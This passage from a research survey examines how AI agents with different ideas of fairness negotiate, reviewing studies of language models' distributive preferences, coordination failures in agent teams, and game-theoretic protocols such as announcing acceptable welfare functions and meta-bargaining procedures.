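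Among the mismatches studied so far, the best-supported harms come from two players both claiming priority and from a demand for equal payoffs where roles are unequal. The case against pairing two players who both yield is mostly theoretical, since the altruists who trained together avoided deadlock but ended up with an unequal division. A mixture of selfish and generous agents often works because one will take what the other will give up. To predict whether two separately trained agents will clash, a developer would therefore need to know what each would claim in its actual role, as well as how much it cares about the other.

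## Language-model agents with different ideas of fairness

Researchers wrote the reinforcement learners' goals as formulas. A language model that negotiates for someone usually has no such formula. Its idea of fairness comes from its training text and its developer's feedback, and even the developer may not know what that idea is. For normative disagreement to arise between such agents, models from different developers would have to favour different distributions, and the difference would have to stop them from agreeing. Researchers have measured the preferences of many models but have hardly tested what happens when models with different preferences negotiate.

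### What leading models choose

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models allocate tasks to twelve smaller language models of very different ability. Each task counted as a benefit to its recipient. An allocator could favour the strongest recipients, which produced more correct answers for the computing power used, or spread the tasks more evenly. The fairness score is 1 when every recipient gets the same number of tasks and approaches 0 when one gets them all. The table shows some of the results, with three mechanical rules for comparison.

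| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.637 | 47.61 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 0.415 | 44.26 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had least | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Rule: choose among the best performers | 0.250 | 122.19 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian. All 20 models spread the tasks less evenly than random choice would have. But even the most efficient model scored only 69.46, far below the rule that chose among the best performers, so the models weren't very good at maximizing efficiency either. Differences in skill also make it harder to compare developers. GPT-5 was both less fair and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3, which a difference in values can't explain by itself. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4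 seem more to differ in priorities, since each did better than the other on one measure.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite tendency in medical decisions. The study tested 11 models from seven developers on 208 cases in which two defensible treatment decisions served different ethical values. All 11 ranked justice above benefiting the patient, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's wishes, and they mostly treated justice as equal division, even when one patient's need was greater. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were in both studies, favoured equal shares as medical advisers but concentrated work on the able as managers.

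The setting also mattered in the medical study. Models favoured justice when a committee decided, but moved towards the patient's benefit when a clinician decided and towards the patient's wishes when the patient decided. About 60 percent of the cases with an identifiable decision-maker involved a committee, so the overall preference for justice partly reflects the mix of cases.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge their own share. In a typical question, the model is one of four pirates who have divided ten items, and it has to say whether its share is acceptable or it would like to swap with another pirate. Each model answered the same questions that 150 people had answered earlier. The researchers compared several standards of fairness, including proportionality (everyone gets at least a quarter of the total, by their own valuation) and envy-freeness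 (nobody prefers another's share to their own). The next table shows how often each respondent judged its share fair.

| Respondent | Asked if the share is acceptable | Asked whether to swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58% | 36% |

The OpenAI and Google models are almost indistinguishable here, but the two DeepSeek models differ widely from each other, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of how demanding it will be. The strongest reasoning models almost always accepted envy-free divisions and almost never accepted divisions that met only weaker standards. People accepted the weaker ones about half the time.

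Han and colleagues point out that this strictness could block deals that the people a model represents would have accepted. Suppose two agents must decide who gets a single item that both want, and they cannot toss a coin or pay each other. Whoever goes without will envy the other, so the only envy-free outcome is that neither gets it. Two agents that both insisted on envy-freeness would leave the item unused, even though they agreed completely about what is fair.

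There is some evidence that older models differed more. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) gave ten allocation problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude chose an envy-free allocation in 51.1 percent of its answers, and no other model exceeded the human rate of 43.8 percent. Llama, Gemini and Claude were rather inconsistent across problems, so it is hard to attribute a definite welfare function to any of them.

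Even a consistent set of answers might not predict how a model bargains. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, instructed models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, such as concern for others or for the environment. They compared the models' choices in 15 standard preference tests with their play in three games about shared resources. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. Watching an agent bargain is therefore probably a better way for developers to learn what it will accept than giving it a questionnaire.

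Leading models make different distributive choices, but these choices seem to vary at least as much between settings as between developers. Nobody has shown that one company's models are reliably utilitarian and another's reliably egalitarian.

### Giving an agent an ethical framework

If models don't come with a stable principle, researchers can try to give them one. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) did this in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, in simulated debates about hospital triage. They first needed a problem on which ethical frameworks would disagree. They call a problem degenerate if a single allocation is best under every welfare function being considered, because agents with different principles would then all recommend the same allocation.

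Dividing a cake among people who differ only in how hungry they are is degenerate in this sense, since the hungriest person gets the largest slice under every framework. The paper's non-degenerate version has six people with more unusual tastes. Alex enjoys each additional slice more than the one before. Eli doesn't like cake but values being included, so he gets the same small benefit from a slice of any size. Total benefit is largest when Alex gets the whole cake, but maximising the smallest benefit requires giving Eli a piece, so no division is best under both functions.

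The running game passes this test because its utilitarian and egalitarian choices differ. But a game can pass even if two particular functions in the set agree, as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions do here. Experimenters who pair two agents therefore need to check whether those agents' functions conflict.

In the triage debates, two agents proposed ways to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and surgical slots among eight patients. One agent could consult documents that set out an ethical framework. Its partner either had no framework or had instructions to put certain demographic groups ahead of medical need. The agents argued for three rounds, and then each submitted a final allocation. The 600 debates covered every combination of 50 patient groups, six frameworks and two kinds of partner, and used the open models Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

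The table shows how the instructed agent's final allocations scored when its partner had no framework. Expected survival is each patient's chance of survival multiplied by the share of their needs met, summed over all patients. The last column is the smallest share of needs met for any patient.

| Agent's framework | Expected survival (higher is better) | Inequality (lower is better) | Worst-off patient (higher is better) |
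|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.170 | 0.268 | 0.504 |
| Egalitarian | 5.107 | 0.264 | 0.673 |
| Rawlsian | 4.938 | 0.302 | 0.668 |
| Prioritarian | **5.541** | 0.227 | **0.743** |
| Care ethics | 5.395 | **0.131** | 0.703 |

The prioritarian agent, whose framework gives extra weight to disadvantaged people, beat three other agents on their own measures. It achieved higher expected survival than the utilitarian agent, lower inequality than the egalitarian agent, and a better outcome for the worst-off patient than the Rawlsian agent. Chaki and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lean towards prioritarianism whatever their instructions.

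Another explanation is that the agents were not very good at optimising. If one agent could raise both the total and the minimum, the others had room to improve on both and never reached the point where they would have had to choose between the two based on their principles. The scoring makes this more likely because it counts a need as met when a patient receives any positive amount. Giving everyone a little medicine and nursing therefore satisfies those needs completely, and only the beds, ventilators and surgical slots remain seriously scarce.

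The biased partner had a modest effect on the instructed agent. The Rawlsian agent's score for the worst-off patient fell from 0.668 to 0.593. Its partner's allocation scored 0.061, compared with 0.503 when the partner debated a prioritarian. Chaki and colleagues argue that the instructed agents partly corrected the bias by contesting it.

These results don't show what happens when two agents with assigned principles disagree, because the partner had either no assigned principle or a prejudice. The debates also could not break down, since each agent submitted its own allocation and lost nothing if the two were incompatible. The equivalent in the running game would be to give each player the payoff for the concert it recommended, whether or not the players met there.

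### Fair and aggressive drivers

In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two agents lost value when they disagreed. One represented all the autonomous vehicles on a road and the other all the human-driven ones, and each claimed a share of the road space. They had a deal as soon as their claims added up to no more than the whole road, and any unclaimed space went unused. Each extra round reduced the value of the outcome by 10 percent. After five rounds without a deal, the road was split in proportion to traffic.

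Zhou and colleagues told each agent either to get as much space as possible or to seek a division fair to both sides. Each cell in the next table gives the agreement rate over 135 negotiations in which the agents also received general facts about traffic and safety.

| | Human-driven side aggressive | Human-driven side fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous side aggressive** | 31.85% | 54.81% |
| **Autonomous side fair** | 83.70% | 99.26% |

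Two fair agents almost always reached a deal, but 36 of their 134 agreements left more of the road unclaimed than the researchers' threshold for efficient use allowed. The aggressive pairs reached only 43 agreements, and all but one used the road efficiently. Yielding is a much safer mistake in this game than in the running game, where two players who both yield miss each other completely. Here they lose only the part of the road that neither claims.

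A lone fair agent helped far more on the autonomous side than on the human-driven side. The coin-game results also depended strongly on which player held which welfare function. Removing the facts about traffic raised the rate of agreement with a fair human-driven side from 54.81 to 70.37 percent. This may be because, in the transcripts, the agent for human drivers used those facts to justify asking for more space, citing slower reactions and larger safety gaps, and could still regard the larger claim as fair. This is perhaps the closest these experiments come to a dispute between principles, since one side appealed to need. But the other side was trying to get as much as it could, so the failures to agree still don't come from two rival ideas of fairness.

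The agents were also two copies of one small model, Gemma 3 12B, and the instruction to be fair didn't define fairness. A companion paper with the same design, *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), reports that 750 of 1,080 negotiations ended in agreement. At least one agent responded to pressure or a dismissal by raising its claim in all 330 negotiations that broke down and in 2.7 percent of those that ended in agreement. The setup explains part of this difference, because higher claims are harder to fit on one road and pairs that agreed in the first round had little time to escalate.

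### When both sides split things equally

Two agents can also share an idea of fairness that lowers their joint reward. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, pairs of models bought resources from a common pool for private projects, and both got nothing if their combined orders exceeded the pool. They requested identical amounts in 12.5 percent of rounds, and 48.8 percent of those rounds fell short of the largest possible joint reward. The paper describes the equal split as a shortcut, since it sounds reasonable and saves the agents from finding out what each of them needs.

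These results are less bad than they look. On average across all pairings and levels of conflict in the paper, about 48 percent of rounds missed the joint optimum. If that figure and the one for equal splits count failures in the same way, equal splits did no worse than the average round. The joint optimum is also the largest total payoff, which is a utilitarian standard. In the running example, a pair that always went to Stravinsky would get only 80 percent of the largest total, but an egalitarian would not object.

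A follow-up with one pair of models supports the shortcut explanation better. When Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini could see each other's projects from the start, equal splits with poor results fell from 5.0 to 1.7 percent of rounds. But an egalitarian pair might also have changed its behaviour, because equal amounts of wood and stone don't usually produce equal rewards. With full information, the pair still reached the joint optimum about as often as before, and the agents became more likely to repeat an allocation after a round that went badly without exceeding the supply.

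The models rarely took turns. The agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next only 16.3 percent of the time, and it alternated across all four rounds in 2.2 percent of cases. Without turn-taking, the agents in the running game have only two options, each unacceptable to somebody.

The study's results for mixed pairs are reassuring. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, the models most and least inclined to split equally, did better together than with copies of themselves when goals conflicted most. The other two mixed pairings also did at least as well as either partner with its own copy. Nobody had measured what any of the models considered fair, so this shows only that any differences in their ideas of fairness did not make their deals fail.

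In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate contracts that covered price and other terms, such as delivery speed and length of lease. Changing the price only moves money from one side to the other, but changing the other terms can make both sides better off. The models often reached deals, but the best of them scored only 42.3 out of 100, largely because they failed to find the trades that would have created more value. Agreement rates alone would have hidden much of this shortfall.

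### Failures that need no dispute about fairness

Agents that work for different people can fail for more ordinary reasons than disagreement about fairness. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each agent served one user. The users had competing requests, but the agents in a team were copies of the same model, so they had no reason to hold different principles.

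In one environment, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. In larger teams, many agents never acted at all. In another environment, personal assistants put together a group order or booking. The agent that finalised it had usually been sent the crucial request but had the message in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time, a problem that a shared welfare function would not have fixed. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, Opus 5 succeeded in 73.1 percent of the reruns, compared with 45.5 percent without it.

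One result does concern priorities. Four users wanted their code merged before a release, and there wasn't time to merge everyone's. The coordinator merged the changes almost exactly in order of value, while the teams' order matched the order of value for fewer than half of the pairs of changes. Opus 5 teams achieved 81 percent of the possible value, and about 97 percent when the agents learned the release manager's order of priority. The agents had lacked a common ranking rather than held two incompatible ones, and somebody with authority could solve that problem by announcing the order.

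These failures can be mistaken for normative disagreement. If two agents with different principles do badly together, the cause may be unread messages or inaction, and two agents with the same principle might have done just as badly.

### An early test bed and a direct test

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy to study bargaining problems. In Diplomacy, seven powers fight over territories called supply centres. In the adapted version, a power earns points each year for every supply centre it controls beyond the number of military units it keeps. All the powers can therefore gain by disarming, but one that disarms carelessly risks being invaded.

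*Welfare Diplomacy* illustrates a bargaining problem with a simplified board on which two players border the same neutral supply centre. Either player could take the centre while everyone disarms. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria, but each player prefers the one in which it gets the centre. The paper describes similar conflicts as likely in the full game but does not prove that they occur. In its experiments, most of the language-model agents, which used 2023 models such as GPT-4, earned high joint welfare by disarming, but other players could exploit them. The main tests used copies of the same model and scored them by the product of their points. The game is a suitable setting for studying normative disagreement, but the experiments did not measure it because they did not pair agents that had different welfare functions.

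A direct test would need models from separate training runs, preferably by different developers, with principles known to differ. Writing "be egalitarian" in the instructions is not enough, as the triage study shows. The experimenters would first have to check that each agent follows its principle when it decides alone, in either role.

The agents would then need to play an asymmetric game, such as the running example, in which failing to agree lowers both agents' payoffs. Each utilitarian agent should play an egalitarian one from another developer, in both roles, with and without a chance to talk. These pairs need to be compared with pairs from the same two developers that share a principle. If the mixed-principle pairs failed in 40 percent of rounds and the same-principle pairs in 15 percent, the ordinary difficulty of working with a stranger could explain 15 percentage points of the mixed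 pairs' failure rate but not the other 25.

A second game could test whether the extra failures come from the agents' different welfare functions. Suppose matching on Bach paid (6,7), matching on Stravinsky paid (4,8) and a mismatch still paid nothing. Player 2 would still prefer Stravinsky, but Bach now has both the larger total and the larger minimum, so utilitarian and egalitarian agents should both choose it. If mixed-principle pairs still failed more often than same-principle pairs here, the cause would be something other than their choice of welfare function.

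Mixed groups need testing even when each group does well on its own. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three people and groups of three language-model agents traded coloured chips. In the medium-difficulty game, people captured 59 percent of the possible gains and the best language-model groups captured 62 percent. But people made offers that followed norms of fairness and that their partners often refused, while GPT-4o agents made generous offers that their partners usually accepted. The experiment never mixed people and models, so it doesn't show how the models' generosity would have fared against human bargainers.

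## Agents that accept more than one welfare function

The simplest way to stop a utilitarian agent from clashing with an egalitarian one is for their developers to agree on a welfare function before training. They would also need to agree on units of payoff and a disagreement point. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists other things developers could standardise, such as rules for recognising and punishing defection, instructions for people who rate an agent's conduct in negotiations, and written guidelines for agents that follow natural-language instructions.

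Making the agreement is harder. If the developers know which roles their agents will have, they face a version of the running game. The Center considers a rule that developers must test every new system against existing ones before release. Later developers would then adapt to the first, but everyone would also have a reason to race to be first. To support its view that ignorance helps developers agree, the Center cites Oran Young, who studies international cooperation. Young argued in 1989 that negotiators who know all the possible agreements push for the one that suits them best, while those who don't have to explore together and may accept a deal that is somewhat wasteful but avoids a stalemate.

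A more drastic option is to build one joint system, so that there is no bargaining between agents. The developers would still have to agree on how the system weighs their goals, and they would have to run a merged organisation. The Center knew of no real case of organisations merging to solve a coordination problem. They usually adopt a common standard instead.

In their March 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues expect agreement on a welfare function to be easy in games as small as the running game. They don't expect full coordination on training to remain practical in more complex systems, so they look for arrangements that need little coordination between developers but capture most of the benefits of full coordination.

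### Announcing acceptable principles

The draft's own example lets each agent accept several welfare functions:

1. Before deployment, each developer trains one policy for every welfare function it is willing to accept, and chooses a default policy.
2. When two agents meet, each announces its set of functions.
3. If the sets overlap, the protocol picks one function from the overlap, with equal odds, and both agents use their policies for it.
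4. If the sets don't overlap, both agents use their default policies.

The draft's test on the running game uses two welfare functions, a utilitarian one (U) that selects Bach and an inequity-averse one (I) that selects Stravinsky. Player 1 defaults to Bach and player 2 to Stravinsky, so they fail to match when their sets of accepted functions don't overlap.

| | Player 2 announces {U} | Player 2 announces {I} | Player 2 announces {U, I} |
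|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 announces {U}** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 announces {I}** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 announces {U, I}** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players announce {U, I}, their average payoffs are (3, 1.5), but this is not an equilibrium. Player 1 could get 4 by announcing only U, and player 2 could get 2 by announcing only I. There are four equilibria in which neither player randomises. In two of them, player 1 announces {U}, player 2 announces either {U} or {U, I}, and the payoffs are (4, 1). In the other two, player 2 announces {I}, player 1 announces either {I} or {U, I}, and the payoffs are (2, 2). So when one player announces a single function, the other gets the same payoff from announcing both functions as from announcing only that one.

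Neither player has a reason to announce only the function that favours the other, because announcing both is never worse and sometimes better. Without those options, the table becomes a game of Chicken:

| | Player 2 insists on I | Player 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on U** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Suppose a share *q* of the agents that player 1 might meet are stubborn. Player 1 expects 4 − 4*q* from being stubborn and 3 − *q* from being flexible, so being flexible is better when *q* is above 1/3, and the same threshold holds for player 2. A developer should therefore build a flexible agent if they expect more than a third of partners to be stubborn, and a stubborn agent if they expect fewer.

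If each player insists with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing that probability. They fail to match one time in nine, and their average payoffs are about (2.67, 1.33). In the equivalent equilibrium of the original game, they fail to match five times in nine and average half as much. So the protocol can help a lot even when both players use it selfishly, although it can't guarantee a match.

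Players lose nothing by being flexible when they don't care which match they reach. The draft applies the same protocol to a pure coordination game in which the players announce actions. Accepting both actions is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning that it does at least as well as any other announcement, whatever the partner does.

A random draw can also waste value. Suppose the friends could attend a third concert, Brahms, with payoffs of (3.2, 1.7). Bach would still maximize the utilitarian function, and Stravinsky could still maximize the inequity-averse one. Two flexible agents would then draw between Bach and Stravinsky and get average payoffs of (3, 1.5), although both would get more from Brahms.

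### Norms and policies that switch between them

Agents don't need to announce anything if they can infer a partner's principle from what it does. In their later paper, Stastny and colleagues describe such agents in terms of norms. A norm specifies how each player should normally act, how each judges whether the other has deviated, and what each does after a deviation. In the repeated version of the running example, one norm is that each player always goes to Bach, even if the other deviates. A second norm is the same with Stravinsky. Agents can use a welfare function to select a norm, but a norm also includes how they judge and punish deviations, so two utilitarian agents could follow different norms if one punished more harshly.

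A norm-adaptive policy can follow different norms depending on what it has observed. Formally, it has a set of at least two norms and a rule that assigns one of them to every history of observations. The rule must assign each norm in the set after at least one history, and the policy must always act as the assigned norm requires.

This definition is quite permissive. An agent that ignores its partner and goes to Bach in odd rounds and Stravinsky in even ones would count as norm-adaptive, because the number of rounds played is part of the history. Whether adaptiveness prevents clashes depends on the rule for switching.

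The rule for switching can itself be a norm, which Stastny and colleagues call a higher-order norm. For example, two agents might both follow the norm "after a clash, pick a principle at random". If one follows that norm and the other follows "after a clash, wait for the partner to give in", they can cooperate, but only under the second agent's principle.

### Tit-for-tat with a set of welfare functions

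The amTFT agents in the earlier experiments each had one welfare function, and they sometimes punished partners for following a different one. Stastny and colleagues replaced the single function with a set:

1. Start with one function from the set, chosen at random or in order of preference.
2. If the partner appears to be following a different welfare function, pick again from the set.
3. If the partner is defecting, punish it as before.

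The order of the last two steps matters because the agent looks for an innocent explanation before it punishes. But the check can't distinguish a selfish player 2 that always goes to Stravinsky from an inequity-averse one, so an agent that accepts inequity aversion will accept that choice from either. The agent's set of accepted welfare functions limits what a selfish partner can gain this way. In the game with matches of (15,10) and (1,11), an agent whose set held only standard welfare functions would never accept (1,11) in every round.

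Suppose that in the repeated version of the running example, player 1 accepts both functions, player 2 accepts only the inequity-averse one, and player 1 notices the disagreement after a single failed match. If player 1 picks between the two functions with equal odds each time, the pair misses one round on average before settling on Stravinsky. Two agents that both accept either function also miss one round on average, then settle on either concert with equal probability.

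Agents can also pick some functions in their set more often than others. If player 1 picks the utilitarian function 90 percent of the time and player 2 still uses equal odds, they settle on Bach nine times out of ten, with average payoffs of (3.8, 1.1) once they match. They still fail to match for only one round on average. If both pick their preferred function 90 percent of the time, each concert is again equally likely, but they fail to match for about 4.6 rounds first. At 99 percent, this rises to about 50 rounds. Each player gains by favouring its preferred function slightly more strongly than its partner does, but when both do this, they only take longer to agree.

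In experiments on the running game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of accepted welfare functions had no function in common. The next table gives the scores for the asymmetric Coin Game, including those of the earlier pairs of fixed agents.

| | Second seat: utilitarian | Second seat: inequity-averse | Second seat: accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First seat: utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
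| **First seat: inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First seat: accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One flexible agent is enough to prevent most of the failure in the worst-scoring pair. The pair's score rises from 0.12 to 0.91 if the utilitarian agent becomes flexible, and to 0.69 if the inequity-averse agent does.

Some pairs did slightly worse with a flexible agent. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, but the score fell to 0.69 when the one in the second seat also accepted inequity aversion. The pair that scored 0.92 fell to 0.85 when its inequity-averse agent became flexible. Stastny and colleagues say that adding functions to an agent's set leaves both players at least as well off. That is plausible if the agent starts with its original function and never misjudges its partner. But an agent that starts with another function, or mistakes clumsy play for a different principle,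 can disrupt a pair that already agreed. The scores have no standard errors, so some of these drops could be noise.

The set contained only two functions, which the researchers had chosen in advance and their agents could recognise. With a larger set, the agent might need many more attempts to find the right function. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving more weight to functions that the partner is likely to use. That would speed up agreement but also make the agent easier to exploit, since a partner gains by appearing committed to its favourite function.

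### The price of being unexploitable

An agent could avoid all disagreement by accepting every Pareto-optimal proposal. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects developers to reject such agents because partners could take advantage of them, and notes that less accommodating agents could still fail to agree. Stastny and colleagues try to measure this risk in the appendix to their paper.

Suppose player 1's policy belongs to an equilibrium that maximises a welfare function *w*, and player 2's policy belongs to an equilibrium that maximises a different function *w*′. Write *V*₁(*w*) for player 1's payoff in the first equilibrium, *V*₁(*w*′) for its payoff in the second, and likewise for player 2. If the two policies meet:

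- player 1 gets at most *V*₁(*w*′)
- player 2 gets at most *V*₂(*w*)

The first limit holds because player 2 is using its policy from the *w*′ equilibrium. If player 1 could get more than *V*₁(*w*′) against that policy, it would have a reason to deviate, and the *w*′ policies would not be an equilibrium. The same reasoning about player 2's deviations gives the second limit.

If player 1 insists on Bach and player 2 insists on Stravinsky, player 1 averages at most 2 per round, what it would get if both always chose Stravinsky, and player 2 averages at most 1, what it would get if both always chose Bach. Two flexible agents average (3, 1.5). To stay within the lower limits, the insistent agents have to choose differently from each other in at least a third of the rounds. They could get exactly (2, 1) by both choosing Bach in a third of the rounds, both choosing Stravinsky in another third,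 and deliberately choosing differently in the rest.

The waste makes the policies unexploitable. Suppose player 2 went to Stravinsky at first but agreed to alternate after a clash. A player 1 that would otherwise have accepted constant Stravinsky could insist on Bach for one round and then average 3 instead of 2. To remove this incentive, player 2 must ensure that insisting earns player 1 no more than 2.

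Stastny and colleagues state a stronger limit, that each player gets at most the smaller of its payoffs in the two equilibria. That would cap every mixed pairing in the running game at (2,1). The limit is correct when each player insists on its own favourite, but equilibrium alone doesn't imply it when each defers to the other.

| | Player 1 gets at most | Player 2 gets at most |
|---|---|---|
| Each insists on its own favourite | 2 | 1 |
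| Each defers to the other's favourite | 4 | 2 |

No pair can average (4,2), because no mixture of the two concerts gives both players that much. But pairs that defer can do better than (2,1). Suppose player 1's egalitarian policy is to go to Stravinsky for as long as player 2 does, and player 2's utilitarian policy is to go to Bach for as long as player 1 does. If the players go to different concerts in the first round, both policies alternate between the concerts from then on, starting with Bach. Player 1's policy is in equilibrium with a partner that always goes to Stravinsky, because this already gives player 2 its maximum of 2, so player 2 can't gain by making player 1 alternate. Likewise, player 2's policy is in equilibrium with a partner that always goes to Bach, which already gives player 1 its maximum of 4. If these two policies meet, they go to different concerts in the first round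 and then average (3, 1.5).

The trade-off between robustness and exploitability is therefore narrower than the paper suggests, because it applies only when an agent gives up something its partner wants. An agent can safely be flexible when its partner offers it more than it asked for. If a utilitarian agent and an egalitarian one meet in randomly assigned roles, both will insist in half of their meetings and both will defer in the other half, so developers could prevent about half of these clashes without making either agent exploitable. The two agents would still need compatible ways of responding to the first failed match.

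Nothing ensures that agents get close to these limits. Stastny and colleagues also show that policies that are optimal for their own welfare functions can do much worse together if each responds to a deviation by permanently holding down its partner's payoff. In the running game, player 1's harshest response is to keep going to Bach, where player 2 can get at most 1. Player 2's harshest response is to keep going to Stravinsky. If both respond this way, both get 0 in every round.

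*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) describes an agent that accepts being exploitable in return for reaching deals. The agent sells a used car and aims for a price at which buyer and seller gain equally. In the paper's theoretical analysis, it drops this aim on its last turn and accepts the buyer's latest proposal if that is better than no deal. The paper proves that the outcome is then an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can be unfair. When two people claim shares of a fixed gain, every pair of claims that exactly uses up the gain is an equilibrium, including 99 percent for one and 1 percent for the other. A buyer who knew how the agent behaves on its last turn could hold out for nearly all of the gain.

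The 30 people who tested the agent apparently didn't exploit its weakness. They paid it $13,032 on average, close to the equal-gain price of $13,000, while a GPT-4 seller got $12,702. But each buyer negotiated with the agent only once and had little chance to find the weakness. Companies that bargain with the same agent every day would have many more chances.

### Bargaining over how to bargain

Letting agents accept several welfare functions gives their developers new choices to disagree about. In the announcement protocol, the developers must choose which sets of functions to announce, and the equilibria of that choice have payoffs of (4,1) and (2,2), the same as the matches in the running game. This is the first step of the regress that the Center on Long-Term Risk warns about, in which settling one dispute starts another.

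The 2021 draft points out that the odds of the draw create a similar problem. Two flexible agents can reach the same average payoffs by varying the odds as by taking turns, so their developers would disagree about the odds just as they disagree about the share of Bach. In this game equal odds give the Nash answer, so they are less neutral than they look.

Even when each welfare function is equally likely to be drawn, the choice of which functions to list can favor one player. If both agents accept the four standard functions, the average payoffs are (3, 1.5), because one function selects Bach, one selects Stravinsky and two select an even mixture. Adding an inequity-averse function that also selects Stravinsky changes the average to (2.8, 1.6). Player 2's developer would therefore want the list to treat inequity aversion and egalitarianism as separate principles, and player 1's developer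 would not.

Another round of announcements doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that agents whose sets don't overlap can announce again without penalty, and that both expect to reach the randomising equilibrium on the second attempt, with expected payoffs of (2.67, 1.33). Giving in to an insistent partner on the first attempt would bring player 1 only 2 and player 2 only 1. Insisting is also better against a flexible partner, so both insist the first time, and they still end without a match one time in nine. A second attempt encourages agents to give in on the first only if delay lowers their payoffs enough.

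Economists have tried to stop the regress by designing a game in which each player names a bargaining solution and strategic reasoning leads them all to name the same one. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), van Damme analysed a procedure that repeatedly trims the claims of players who name different solutions. He assumed that players can name only solutions that are Pareto-optimal, impartial, unaffected by utility scale and risk-sensitive, which means that a player never loses when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. Naming the Nash solution is then the only choice that is an equilibrium in every bargaining game.

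Requiring welfare functions to be independent of utility scale excludes the utilitarian and egalitarian functions, whose choices conflict in the running game. The remaining functions all choose (3, 1.5) there. Van Damme's result can settle a dispute between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions in a game like the ten-unit problem, but its assumptions exclude the dispute between the utilitarian and egalitarian agents.

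Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, removes this restriction. His game lets players name any bargaining solution, works with any number of players, and still supports the Nash solution. A utilitarian and an egalitarian could resolve their dispute by agreeing to play it.

But they would first have to agree to play it, and other games support other solutions. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) builds on Youngsub Chun's 1988 modification of van Damme's procedure, which leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, modified Chun's procedure again and obtained one in which only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every game. An egalitarian developer could therefore propose Naeve-Steinweg's procedure while a supporter of the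 Nash function proposed van Damme's or Trockel's, and they would then disagree about which procedure to use.

We can't settle the disagreement by rejecting the procedures with technical flaws, because researchers have repaired several of them. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's original procedure can produce outcomes that aren't Pareto-optimal, and designed a version that avoids this and still selects the Nash solution. The 2003 paper did much the same for Chun's procedure and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

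An agent with a welfare function fixed in training can't choose which rule to name, so it needs a procedure that takes the conflicting rules as given and finds a compromise. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, propose one that improves the disagreement point in stages until it approaches a Pareto-optimal outcome. For example, each stage could guarantee each player the smaller of the two payoffs that the rules would give it, and both rules would then treat those guarantees as the new disagreement point.

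If one agent follows the Nash function and the other the egalitarian one, their first choices in the running game are (3, 1.5) and (2, 2), so the first guarantees are (2, 1.5). The next choices are (2.5, 1.75) and about (2.33, 1.83), and later choices converge to (2.4, 1.8). This is a reasonable compromise in a case where van Damme's procedure doesn't produce one.

When one agent is utilitarian and the other egalitarian, the egalitarian makes all the concessions. Their first choices are (4,1) and (2,2), so each player is guaranteed at least the lower of their two payoffs, and (2,1) becomes the new disagreement point. The utilitarian choice stays at (4,1) because it doesn't depend on the disagreement point, while the egalitarian choice moves to about (2.67, 1.67) because player 1 now has a higher guarantee. The egalitarian choice moves further towards Bach at every later stage, and the process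 ends at (4,1). Player 1's developer would therefore have a reason to train a utilitarian agent and propose this procedure.

None of these games ends the regress, because each requires a prior agreement to play it. They can still reduce how much the developers have to agree on. One procedure could cover thousands of negotiations, including ones nobody foresaw, and developers can debate it before deployment, when a failed discussion only delays them and they can try again. The games help much less when agents meet without a shared procedure, or when their developers already know that one of them will always be player 1.

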